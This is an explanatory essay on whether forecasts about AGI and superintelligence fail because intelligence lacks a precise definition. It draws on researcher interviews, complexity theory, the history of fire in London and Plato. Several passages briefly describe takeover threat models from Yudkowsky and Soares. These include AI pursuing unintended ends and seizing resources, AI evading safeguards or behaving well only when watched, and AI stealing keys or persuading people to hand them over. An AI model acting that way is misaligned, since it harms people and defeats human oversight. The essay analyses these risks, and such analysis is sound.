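# Does the absence of a precise definition of intelligence undermine forecasts about advanced AI?

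## What is the objection that AI cannot be forecast because intelligence is undefined?

Some forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give probabilities that machines will reach a certain level of ability by a certain year. Others concern what would happen afterwards to employment, the pace of science, or the human species. Both kinds rely on terms that have no agreed definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The charter of the AI company OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote that wording and complain that such definitions mostly suit the economic interests of whoever offers them. In *AI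 labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) points out that generality is also separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

Many people argue that if nobody can say what intelligence is, nobody can predict when a machine will be as intelligent as a human, let alone what a more intelligent machine would do.

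### The researchers who would not give a date

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, began sending AI researchers a list of questions and posting their answers as an *Interview series on risks from AI*. He first asked by what years they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no catastrophe intervened. Several declined to answer. *What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, quotes three researchers who objected to the question. Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main scientific society, wrote "I do not consider this question to be answerable", explaining that he did not accept the common notion of human-level intelligence as meaningful. William Uther did not think the term "well defined",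 and Alan Bundy did not think the concept "well formed".

Besides the missing definition, Hayes, Uther and Bundy objected that "human level" suggests a single scale of intelligence, which none of them believed in. Hayes criticized treating intelligence like sea level, as something measured along a single line. In his longer answer in *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI 3*, Uther pointed out that machines already played chess better than the best humans, yet no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, gave the fullest version of the argument. He traced the error to a linear model of intelligence, rather like IQ, on which every animal species has its place and AI is gradually advancing. He preferred to picture a space with many dimensions, where AI systems occupy different points from any animal. For example, IBM's Deep Blue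 beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, not even move the pieces on the board, and the car that won a 2007 urban driving contest could not play chess.

Half of that argument is now outdated. Each system on Bundy's list did one thing, and he expected automation to continue as a coalition of specialized systems. Later language models will attempt almost any task a user can describe, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, could tell Musser that AGI arrived with them. The other half still holds. A system can be far better than people in one respect and worse in another, so AI may reach human level at different times for different abilities.

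That is not the same as having no answer. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, also complained that intelligence has many components, but he replaced Kruel's question with one he could answer: when will AI be able to do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do? His dates, in *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI 2*, were 2030, 2050 and 2100. Readers on the forum soon found ambiguities in the new wording. They asked whether holding a door open counts as a job, and whether all jobs count equally or in proportion to the number of people who do them. These are fair questions, but Nilsson could have settled them in another sentence or two, which would have been impossible if his question had no content.

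Kruel changed his wording to ask about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Two of the next respondents, Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, gave dates without complaint, and both put even odds on such AI by 2030. A third, Paul Cohen, still would not give a date. Uther called "automated science" a much clearer question than human-level AGI. These replies suggest that much of the trouble lay in the phrase "human level", though there were only a handful of them and some researchers had answered the original wording without objecting.

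The objectors also forecast more than their objection seems to allow. Uther called the question poorly specified, but added that "super-intelligences" were far enough away not to be urgent, which is a forecast of timing. Bundy predicted that AI's areas of "dumbness" would shrink but not disappear. Nilsson gave a 90 percent chance that an AI at human level would make itself massively superhuman within five years, and a 0.01 percent chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction this century. One could accept his dates and reject his estimate of the danger, or the reverse, but each would require different evidence.

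### Which kind of definition is missing

People want different things from a definition. A dictionary definition describes how speakers use a word, and intelligence is easy to define in this sense. The Compact Oxford defines it as "the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills".

A stipulated definition is an author's statement of how they will use a word. In Intelligence Explosion's 2011 essay *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Muehlhauser uses "intelligence" to mean "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in many kinds of environment, divided by the resources it uses. He divides by resources because a gift of ten billion dollars would greatly increase a person's power to achieve goals without making that person more intelligent. A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be useless or so far from ordinary usage that readers keep forgetting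 it.

An operational definition specifies the observation or test that settles whether a word applies. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring famously defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Anyone can apply this definition, but it leaves open whether the tests measure anything worth caring about. Nilsson's threshold of 80 percent of jobs is both stipulated and operational.

Intelligence has many definitions, so it is not quite true that it is undefined. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence is a property that an individual agent has as it interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well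 the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They summarized these as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they had also turned into a mathematical formula.

If the word "intelligence" had no meaning, learning, problem-solving and adaptation would hardly turn up again and again in the list of definitions. The summary of what the definitions share is open to question, though. Legg and Hutter were looking for a single definition and picked out the common features by reading through the list, so another reader might have picked differently. Some definitions don't fit the summary. Boring's mentions no goals, one psychologist's simply lists faculties (sensation, perception, memory and so on), and Howard Gardner's ties intelligence to what a culture values. The list also lacks an operational definition that everybody accepts.

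Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make an updated version of the objection about AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and argue that seven well-known definitions each fail at least one of these tests. They judge four to be inconsistent because human abilities are not really general, so a machine with human abilities would not be general either. That may be a good reason to drop the word "general", but it is a poor reason to doubt a forecast. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do, and such a system will or will not exist in 2035 whatever we call it. Their criticism of the definition in OpenAI's charter does matter for forecasting. They argue that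 nobody could assess whether a system meets it without testing the system on an ever-growing set of tasks.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI cannot be forecast because intelligence is undefined may be claiming that the forecast is meaningless, that nobody could check it, or that nobody knows enough to make it. People often treat these as one claim, but evidence against one may not count against the others.

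The strongest form of the objection is that the term "intelligence" is meaningless. Peter Bentley, another of Kruel's respondents, called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase", and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks the same of intelligence itself. The way to test this is to ask forecasters to make their case without the word. Muehlhauser illustrates the method with two people who argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in a brain, and once they have said so they have nothing left to dispute. If all disagreement about AI were of this kind, it would vanish as soon as people said what they meant.

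Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near to people using different definitions without saying so. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey that shows how much the definition can matter. AI researchers' median date for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median date for full automation of labor, when every occupation could be fully automated, was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two for the same event. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people who share a definition can still disagree. Co-workers with much the same background and evidence come to widely different views on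 timing and risk. This remaining disagreement is about the world, so the objection that AGI forecasts are empty fails as a general claim, though it can be fair when applied to a particular speaker. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, so he would need to give a longer one before listeners could do much with a date from him.

The charge that nobody could check the forecast when its date arrives depends on whether independent judges, looking at the same record of what a system did, would reach the same verdict. The evidence so far is discouraging. When a research team announced in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in a new model, the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed over whether it counted, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 the chief executive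 of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both suggested that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes. More ordinary terms can have the same problem. Muehlhauser asks which machine was the first self-driving car: one that followed a buried cable, the van that crossed the United States in 1995 and steered itself for 98.2 percent of the way, or something later. He reasonably concludes that the vagueness did little to hinder engineers, though it would have made a bet on the year hard to settle. Vagueness of this sort makes a date uncertain by however long the technology takes to pass through the borderline cases, which may be months or decades.

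The claim of ignorance depends least on how intelligence is defined. In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that we have no coherent theory of what general intelligence is or why people have more of it than dogs, and that we do not know why large language models work as well as they do. He contrasts this with the Apollo program, whose engineers knew how far away the moon was and had a theory of gravity, so Isaac Newton could in principle have checked their calculations. With AI, he argues, we can see progress but do not know how far there is to go.

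An agreed definition would not tell us how far away advanced AI is. Seismologists have an exact definition of a magnitude-seven earthquake but cannot predict the day of the next one. The track record of forecasts that extend a trend without a theory behind it would bear on Evans's claim. He can point to Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within eight years. On the other side, Sarma and colleagues note that the performance of AI models has followed fairly regular curves as developers add computing power. They also describe a measure that puts people and machines on one chart, which Evans thought impossible. It is the length of task an AI system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Yet they concede that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its forecasters are. Ignorance is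 the most serious of the three charges against forecasts of timing.

### Would computational hardness serve better?

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, makes all three complaints in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams (2026) argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that would let us prove theorems about it or compute its limits. He concludes that fears of superintelligence rest on intuition, and he calls "p(doom)", the probability that a person gives to an AI catastrophe, a "type error". He would rather reason about what AI can and cannot do from the hardness of problems, which computer science defines exactly.

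The notion comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size *n* of the instance. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer. For the problems theorists call NP-complete, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. One example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. These results hold for every possible program, however clever. Adams infers that hard problems constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people, and that engineers could build further constraints from them, as cryptographers already do.

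The argument is weak where it moves from "every case" to the cases that come up in practice. Hardness results of this kind rule out a fast method that never fails, but not one that usually works. According to *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026), modern programs solve some logical formulas with millions of variables. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) makes the same distinction for stronger limits, such as the proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Individual instances may still be easy. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) explains that deciding what is provable is hard in the theorists' sense even for simple propositional logic, yet mathematicians still prove theorems.

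AI itself is the most awkward example for Adams. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that the result does not make every practical case of training hard. Engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable weights. A forecast based only on the hardness result would have missed nearly all the progress in neural networks that followed.

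A superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, because that would require a search too large for any computer. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that this may hardly matter, since rules of thumb produce very strong play with far less computation. Chess programs already beat every human without playing perfectly. So a limit that applies to both people and machines cannot show that machines will stay close to the human level.

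Hardness does give protection in cryptography, because the designers choose the problem and draw instances at random so that typical instances are hard, not just the worst ones. Even a very capable AI should be unable to read a well-encrypted message without the key. It might still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, and we can't use complexity theory to estimate how likely that is.

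Adams also argues, independently of hardness, that anyone who proposes extreme measures, such as nationalizing the industry or banning whole branches of research, should first produce a formal theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory. Drastic policies do need strong support, but governments prepare for wars and epidemics without theorems about either, and Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners work out responses without waiting for agreement on the probabilities. How much evidence a policy needs depends on its drawbacks and on what it might prevent, and a definition of intelligence would not determine either of these.

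## What does the comparison with fire show?

The usual answer to the demand for a definition of intelligence is that people managed without one for fire. For most of history nobody could say correctly what fire was, yet people lit it, cooked with it, feared it and planned their towns around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, has drawn the comparison at least twice, once alone and once with his colleague Nate Soares, to make different points.

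### Two uses of the comparison

In the 2018 podcast episode *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, Sam Harris began by asking Yudkowsky to define intelligence. Yudkowsky put the definition off, saying that researchers disagree about it and that in such cases it helps to go back to what anyone can observe. A few centuries ago, he said, the truly wise would have described fire as "the sort of orangey bright hot stuff that comes out of wood" and added that it spreads along wood, while less wise people would have defined it as the release of phlogiston (a substance that chemists once believed in) or as one of the four elements. His matching observation about intelligence was that humans can build space shuttles and go to the moon, mice can't, and the difference seems to have something to do with brains.

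This advice is about the order in which to work, and Yudkowsky does not object to definitions. A moment later he accepted a definition from Harris much like Legg and Hutter's, based on the ability to meet goals, and then refined it. In the refined version, an agent ranks all possible futures by preference and achieves its goals to the extent that it moves the actual outcome up that ranking. If this account turned out to be wrong, the difference between humans and mice would still need explaining.

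His description of fire supports a forecast, because anyone who knows that fire spreads along wood can predict that the rest of the woodpile will burn. The description of intelligence supports a less specific one. Humans reach the moon and mice don't, so one can guess that a more intelligent being would do things humans cannot, but not which things.

Yudkowsky and Soares used fire for a different purpose in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. Similarly, if machines turned the surface of the Earth into their own infrastructure and gave off enough waste heat to boil the oceans, people would die with or without a precise definition of intelligence. They add that humans made fire before they understood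 combustion, and are now well on the way to making intelligent machines they do not understand either.

They treat "intelligence" as a label for an "observed natural phenomenon that we don't yet understand well". As evidence that the phenomenon exists, they mention that over thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They also apply the label to what a system can do, however it does it. An AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would change the world just as much even if critics said it was not truly intelligent, and even if they were right on some definitions.

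### The argument in steps

Put together, and extended in the way that a forecaster would need, the argument runs as follows:

1. For most of history people had no correct definition or theory of fire.
2. Fire burned them all the same.
3. They were able to make fire all the same.
4. Intelligence resembles fire in being something that people can observe before they can define it.
5. So the lack of a definition neither prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves nor protects them from such machines.
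6. People could also foresee much of what fire would do.
7. So people can foresee much of what such machines would do.

Up to step 5, fire mainly serves as a counterexample. Someone who says that superintelligence cannot be dangerous because nobody knows what intelligence is seems to assume that undefined things are harmless. Fire is an exception, and one exception is enough to refute that assumption. Fire is also a counterexample to the assumption that nobody can build what they cannot define. Fires and computers have little in common, but a counterexample to a general rule doesn't have to resemble the case in dispute.

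The comparison with fire shows only that people can sometimes make a thing without understanding it. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold without a theory of the elements, and they failed because no chemical process can do it. The first people to light fires knew even less and succeeded. So not knowing how a thing works doesn't settle whether attempts to make it will succeed. AI developers are in a better position than the alchemists, who never made any gold. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to chess programs that play far better than any human. But that evidence comes from the record of AI, and the comparison with fire adds nothing to it.

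Steps 6 and 7 are harder. A forest fire burns people regardless of what they know, but their ability to foresee it depends very much on their knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that the comparison with fire settles this. Their sentence about boiling oceans begins with "if", and they leave the case for expecting anything so extreme to four later chapters of the book. Those chapters argue that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, that nobody would have intended these ends, that taking resources people need to survive would help the machines achieve them, and that the machines could build their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable. A reader could accept everything about fire and still reject any of these four claims.

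The comparison with fire can still help with step 7, though more modestly, if people really did foresee fire's effects without understanding it. That would show that foresight without a definition is at least possible, and we could then ask what made it possible. London's history is a good place to look because Londoners wrote down their rules and prices.

### What Londoners foresaw without chemistry

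The phlogiston theory, which Yudkowsky's less wise people would have given, came late. In 1669 the German chemist Johann Joachim Becher proposed that things burn because they contain a fiery substance, and from 1697 Georg Ernst Stahl developed this idea into the theory of phlogiston. On this view, burning wood releases its phlogiston and leaves ash behind, and a candle under a jar goes out because the air around it can absorb no more. The theory explained a good deal, but chemists thought that a metal also lost phlogiston when strong heat turned it to powder, yet the powder weighed more than the original metal.

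In the 1770s the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier weighed substances before and after heating them, some of them in sealed vessels, and traced the extra weight to the air. He concluded that a burning substance combines with one part of the air, which he named oxygen, and by the end of the century most chemists had given up the phlogiston theory. But Lavoisier thought heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, and physicists did not abandon that idea until the middle of the nineteenth century. Anyone who insisted on a correct theory before making forecasts about fire would have had to wait at least until then.

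Londoners took precautions against fire without waiting for a precise definition of it. London Museum's *Three myths about the Great Fire of London* dates the City's ban on thatched roofs to 1189. After a fire killed around 3,000 people in 1212, the authorities reinforced the ban and ordered owners to roof new houses with tiles, shingles or boards. From 1580 successive governments also called for brick in their building regulations, but according to Gresham College's *London's Great Fire and its Aftermath*, most houses in the City were still timber-framed at the time of the Great Fire in 1666. That fire destroyed 13,200 houses and 87 churches, according to UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*.

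Parliament passed that Act, the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666*, in February 1667, which was still 1666 in the English calendar of the time. It hoped to prevent great fires, as far as "humane Providence" could foresee them, through the material and form of the new buildings. It wrote that brick was "more safe against future perills of Fire" and required outside walls of brick or stone, except for oak around shop fronts. It also set a minimum thickness for the walls between neighboring houses, a brick and a half in the smallest class of house, and let the mayor and aldermen keep trades that were "perilous in respect of Fire" out of the main streets.

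These rules rest on forecasts that fire will get through a timber wall more easily than a brick one, and that some trades will start more fires than others. Nobody involved could have explained what burning is, and Becher had not even proposed his fiery substance yet.

Insurers put numbers on the danger. Nicholas Barbon set up the first fire insurance company, the Fire Office, in 1680. In its 1698 list of rates, described in London Museum's *Printed Ephemera*, a year's insurance cost six shillings for a brick house and twice as much for a timber one. If the company wanted the same margin on both, it must have expected to pay about twice as much in claims on timber houses. The museum presumes that this was the reason for the difference, though the price may also have depended on what customers were willing to pay.

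The City of London had its own fire insurance scheme. Miranda Clow's thesis at the Royal College of Art reproduces the City's 1681 table of prices for insuring brick houses. Owners could buy cover for a fixed term or for ever, and cover for ever cost £4 for each £100 of value. At six percent, the interest rate Parliament had set in the Rebuilding Act for debts between neighbors over shared walls, £4 would earn 0.24 percent of the £100 each year. Leaving aside its expenses, the City would therefore have broken even if fires destroyed about one insured house in 400 in an average year.

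That is a quantitative forecast with no end date, made about a century before Lavoisier explained combustion. It may not have been a good one, but insurers could compare their prices with claims and adjust them, and they had many houses to learn from. London Museum reports that one in ten London houses had insurance by 1690.

### What they got wrong

The Act that set sensible rules about building in brick also made 2 September a permanent day of fasting, so that citizens could reflect on the "manifold Iniquities" for which Parliament believed the fire was a judgment. This false account of the cause did little harm because the rules about walls did not depend on it, though it would have done more if Parliament had relied on fasting alone.

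The more instructive failure was in predicting the scale of future fires. Garrioch (2016), in *1666 and London's Fire History*, finds that London had no really large fires in the four centuries before 1666 but fifty or more in the two centuries after it, despite stronger measures to prevent and fight them. Rapid growth, shoddy building and the continued use of timber were part of the reason. Garrioch also points to London's growing sea trade, which filled riverside stores with new, highly flammable products, so the old ways of controlling fire were no longer enough.

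These figures also make it harder to say how well the medieval rules had worked. John Stow, who surveyed the city in 1598, credited the ban on thatch with the long absence of great fires, and the Museum of London agrees that the regulations appear to have succeeded. If Garrioch is right, part of the explanation may be that medieval London contained less material that burned so fiercely.

Better chemistry would not have prevented this mistake, because the people who made the rules already knew that some goods burn more easily than others. Without a forecast of trade, they could not know how much of these goods merchants would be storing by the Thames in 1750. Forecasts about AI have the same difficulty, since a system's effects depend partly on what people connect it to and how many copies they run, and no definition of intelligence covers either.

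Chemistry did help people predict how unfamiliar fires would behave. CQUniversity's *What actually is fire?* explains that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat. People had long known that water and smothering put out most fires. With the theory, one can also predict failures of these methods that someone who knew only wood fires would not expect. Gunpowder burns without air because the saltpeter in it supplies the oxygen, and water makes burning magnesium worse because the metal takes oxygen from the water.

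The theory helps in these cases, and a definition alone would not have. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works on the brain, used to ask her students to imagine a Martian visiting the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus and whispering that burning wood is rapid oxidation. Albertus would then have had the right definition, but he had no chemistry to connect it to, so it would not have helped him protect a barn from fire. The physicist who explains the three ingredients of fire for CQUniversity knows the chemistry and still remarks that fire can be hard to define.

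### People had seen fires

All of this foresight came from experience. By 1666 Londoners had seen wood burn many times, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. I think this is the most important difference between the two cases, and it would remain even if everybody agreed on a definition of intelligence.

Later in the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky replies with the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. If those players could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as it did, so its moves had to be partly unpredictable to them. People watching could still predict that it would win. He suggests that we may similarly be able to predict something about where a superintelligence would end up without knowing how it would get there.

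This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a more capable machine must be wholly unpredictable. But it works for AlphaGo because everybody knew the program was trying to win at Go, as its developers had trained it to do. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do. Yudkowsky thinks it is still reasonable to treat such a system as if it were trying to do something, and that this has consequences even if we don't know what. He concedes that the chain of reasoning behind this is "not necessarily slam-dunk".

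AlphaGo also shows that forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can be wrong even when the milestone is precisely defined. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had lost money betting that AlphaGo would not defeat the human champion. The rules of Go left no doubt about what would count as a win, but he misjudged how strong the program was.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is another source of experience. Yudkowsky finds it coherent to imagine an AI so much better than people at nearly everything that humans would contribute about as much to its economy as chimpanzees contribute to ours. The gap shows that a difference in ability can leave one species at the mercy of another. But it is a single case, and natural selection shaped the drives of both species. A machine might have quite different drives, or none that lead to conflict.

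People have sometimes made good forecasts about things that nobody had seen. During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether the explosion might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Experience with wood fires couldn't answer this question, so they relied on nuclear physics and calculated, correctly, that it would not happen. Forecasters of superintelligence have some experience with weaker systems, but no theory nearly as good as the physicists'. That puts them in a worse position than either the physicists or the insurers, though they are not completely ignorant.

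Londoners also survived to learn from their mistakes about fire. The fire of 1212 led to stricter rules about roofs, and the fire of 1666 led to rules about walls. People can learn from much of what AI does in the same way, because a system that gives bad advice or breaks into a computer network leaves evidence they can respond to. Nobody could learn from an error about a catastrophe that killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is a reason for more caution, and it may well be, but it is also a reason to expect forecasts of such a catastrophe to be less reliable than an insurer's forecasts.

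### People could recognize a fire

People can tell whether a house is on fire without consulting a definition. An insurer and a homeowner may argue about who started the fire or what the furniture was worth, but hardly ever about whether there was one. People do disagree about whether a system counts as AGI. In 2023, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI, and other researchers disputed this.

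The lack of a precise definition matters much more for some forecasts than for others. People judging a forecast that AGI will exist by 2030 will have to decide what counts as AGI. But they can judge a forecast that AI will do the work of most scientists, or that machines will cover the land with power stations, by looking at laboratories or at the land. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with their example of a very fast researcher, whose effects would be enormous whatever people called it.

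The reply is weaker when people need to act early. A burning street is easy to recognize, but by then it is too late to build in brick. Londoners were helped by also agreeing on the conditions that come before a fire, such as a thatched roof or a furnace next to a timber wall. If the dangers of AI are real, the equivalent would be agreement about which abilities or behaviors should count as warnings. People would have to define those warnings, but they could do so without defining intelligence.

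### The old category was partly wrong

Before modern physics and chemistry, people counted many bright things as fire that turned out to have little else in common. Burning wood combines with oxygen. The sun gets its heat from nuclear fusion, lightning is air heated by an electric current until it glows, and fireflies produce light by a chemical reaction that gives off hardly any heat.

Patricia Churchland (1995), in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, expects something similar to happen to many of our categories for the mind. Her standard comparison is with caloric, a useful but fundamentally mistaken category. Gregor Mendel's "factor", however, survived in a much altered form as the gene, and sleep has split into several stages with important differences in the brain. A vague category such as "attitude" might disappear altogether. She lists memory, attention and reasoning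 among the categories that scientists are already revising, and it would be surprising if intelligence were exempt.

What is true of one member of a category may not be true of the others. In the nineteenth century, physicists calculated that a sun made of burning coal would last only a few thousand years. Their arithmetic was right, but the sun does not burn as coal does. People who reason from clever humans to clever machines may be making the same mistake, for instance if they expect an AI that writes excellent proofs to have a mathematician's ambitions or common sense.

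On the other hand, nobody had to withdraw the rules about brick when the sun turned out not to be on fire. Those rules were about burning buildings, where the old category was sound, and they would have worked just as well if Londoners had no single word for fire. Churchland, making a different point, describes a microwave cookbook which explained that the oven makes water molecules move faster, so that they bump into each other, and that the resulting friction causes heat. This explanation is confused, because the faster motion already is the higher temperature, but a cook who believed it could still heat food in the oven.

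So if intelligence is a bad category, the risk to a forecast depends on how much the forecast relies on it. A prediction that AI systems will soon write most software relies on it very little. The risk is much greater for a prediction that a system which can write software will therefore also be able to run a company or manipulate a government, because this assumes that one underlying ability is behind all three. Whether such an ability exists is a factual question that the comparison with fire doesn't help answer.

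### Fire does not respond to precautions

Rules of thumb about fire have lasted for centuries largely because fire does not look for ways around a safeguard such as a brick wall. An AI system that pursues goals might find a way around a safeguard, or behave well only while people are watching. Developers also keep changing AI systems, so a rule learned from one generation may fail for the next.

AlphaGo is again the best reply. It and its opponents adapted to each other, and the likely winner was still easier to predict than the next move. People also make useful forecasts about human opponents who respond to precautions, such as armies and burglars, but they know roughly what those opponents want. Once a system can respond to precautions, a forecaster has to know something about its aims as well as its abilities, which was never necessary with fire.

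### Do Yudkowsky and Soares owe an analysis of machines?

A critical online review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book doesn't explain the principles on which AI operates. The reviewer wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to start with those principles, then ask what machines that work on them could do, and only then consider whether to call them intelligent. The book mentions AI's successes at chess and at predicting the structures of proteins, but the reviewer objects that those tasks come with clear goals and plenty of data, while scientific discovery often has neither. The reviewer also finds it odd that the book describes humanity's understanding of intelligence as dismal and yet says that someone will predictably build a superintelligence.

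Those last two claims are consistent. A person striking a flint could be quite sure of getting a fire while knowing nothing about combustion. But that confidence came from having lit fires before, and nobody has built a superintelligence. The reviewer is right that Yudkowsky and Soares need some other source of confidence, and that the comparison with fire does not provide one.

The reviewer's own analysis is no better for forecasting. The reviewer claims that AI finds and reproduces correlations in data, and that there is no evidence this could ever amount to innovation. The second claim already looks dated. The first may be a fair description at some level, but we can't infer from it what such a system can achieve, just as we can't infer from "rapid oxidation" whether a candle or a city is burning. To find out, we have to look at what the systems do.

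A reader who defended the book replied that its title begins with "if". This reader said the book is mainly about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, and that it would be ironic for a book against building one to explain how. Another reader answered that the authors want a worldwide halt to much AI research, which makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly likely and fairly near. Both have a point, since the case for acting now depends on some estimate of the chances even though the conditional claim does not depend on a date.

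The estimate need not come from first principles. Barbon's company had no theory of combustion, but it could sell insurance because it could count the houses that burned. The closest equivalent for AI forecasters is a record of which tasks each generation of systems could do and how quickly the list grew. Such a record can support forecasts about the next few advances. It is less useful for forecasting machines far beyond any in the record, which are the ones that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

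## Is lacking a definition the same as not knowing the thing?

People who say that nobody knows what intelligence is may mean that nobody knows what the word means, exactly which cases it covers, or how intelligence itself works. These kinds of ignorance weaken a forecast to very different degrees.

Suppose a visitor to Provence hears that the mistral will blow tomorrow, and she doesn't know the word. The forecast is useless to her until somebody explains that the mistral is a strong, cold wind from the north, but the explanation doesn't make the forecast any more accurate. How strong the wind has to be to count as a mistral matters only if tomorrow's wind is near the borderline, since a northerly gale will count on anyone's definition. It is more serious if the forecaster can't tell how the air pressure will change overnight, because he may then be wrong however carefully he defines the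 mistral.

A definition can change without any change in what people know about the thing it defines. In January 2006 NASA launched the New Horizons spacecraft toward Pluto, which was then classified as a planet. That August the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded it. The spacecraft still flew past Pluto in July 2015, because its engineers had calculated its course from the law of gravity, which applies whether or not Pluto is called a planet. But a prediction made in 2005 that the solar system would still have nine planets in 2015 turned out to be wrong, only because the definition had changed.

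Unlike the visitor, most people who object to AI forecasts can use the word "intelligence" and understand others who use it. But they don't agree on which systems count as AGI, and they lack a good explanation of how brains or large language models work.

### The view that definitions come first

The idea that we have to define a thing before we can know anything about it goes back to Plato. In his *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. A laborer had killed a servant, so the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens for advice, and the laborer died of cold and hunger. Euthyphro is sure the prosecution is pious, but his relatives are sure it is impious. Socrates asks him what piety is, so as to have "a standard to which I may look" for judging actions. He remarks that people can settle disagreements about numbers or weights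 by calculating or using a scale, whereas disagreements about justice make them enemies.

Asking for a standard is reasonable when the case is this hard, but in Plato's *Meno* Socrates goes further. When Meno asks whether virtue can be taught, Socrates replies that he doesn't know what virtue is, so he can hardly know what it is like. He compares this to trying to tell whether Meno is handsome, rich or noble without knowing anything at all about him. People often object to AI forecasts in the same way, saying that we don't know what intelligence is, so we can't know whether machines will have it or what they would do with it.

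Socrates' comparison supports less than he wants, because being unable to define something is much less serious than knowing nothing about it. Athenians could tell that Meno was rich because they had met him or heard about him, though none of them had a definition of Meno.

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes his main complaint: "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" in which we express them. Geach thought Socrates assumed that people cannot know they are applying a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use for finding out what a word means. Anyone who accepts both assumptions needs a definition before they can trust any example, but cannot use examples to find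 that definition.

Scholars still argue over whether Plato held this view. Wolfsdorf thinks he held a strong form of it, that without knowing what virtue is, one cannot know anything of ethical importance about it. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, whom Wolfsdorf criticizes, think Socrates meant only that one needs a definition to judge cases in general, as an expert would, and that ordinary people can still know a few cases without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* calls a reading of this kind charitable and finds no text that unequivocally commits Socrates to the stronger claim.

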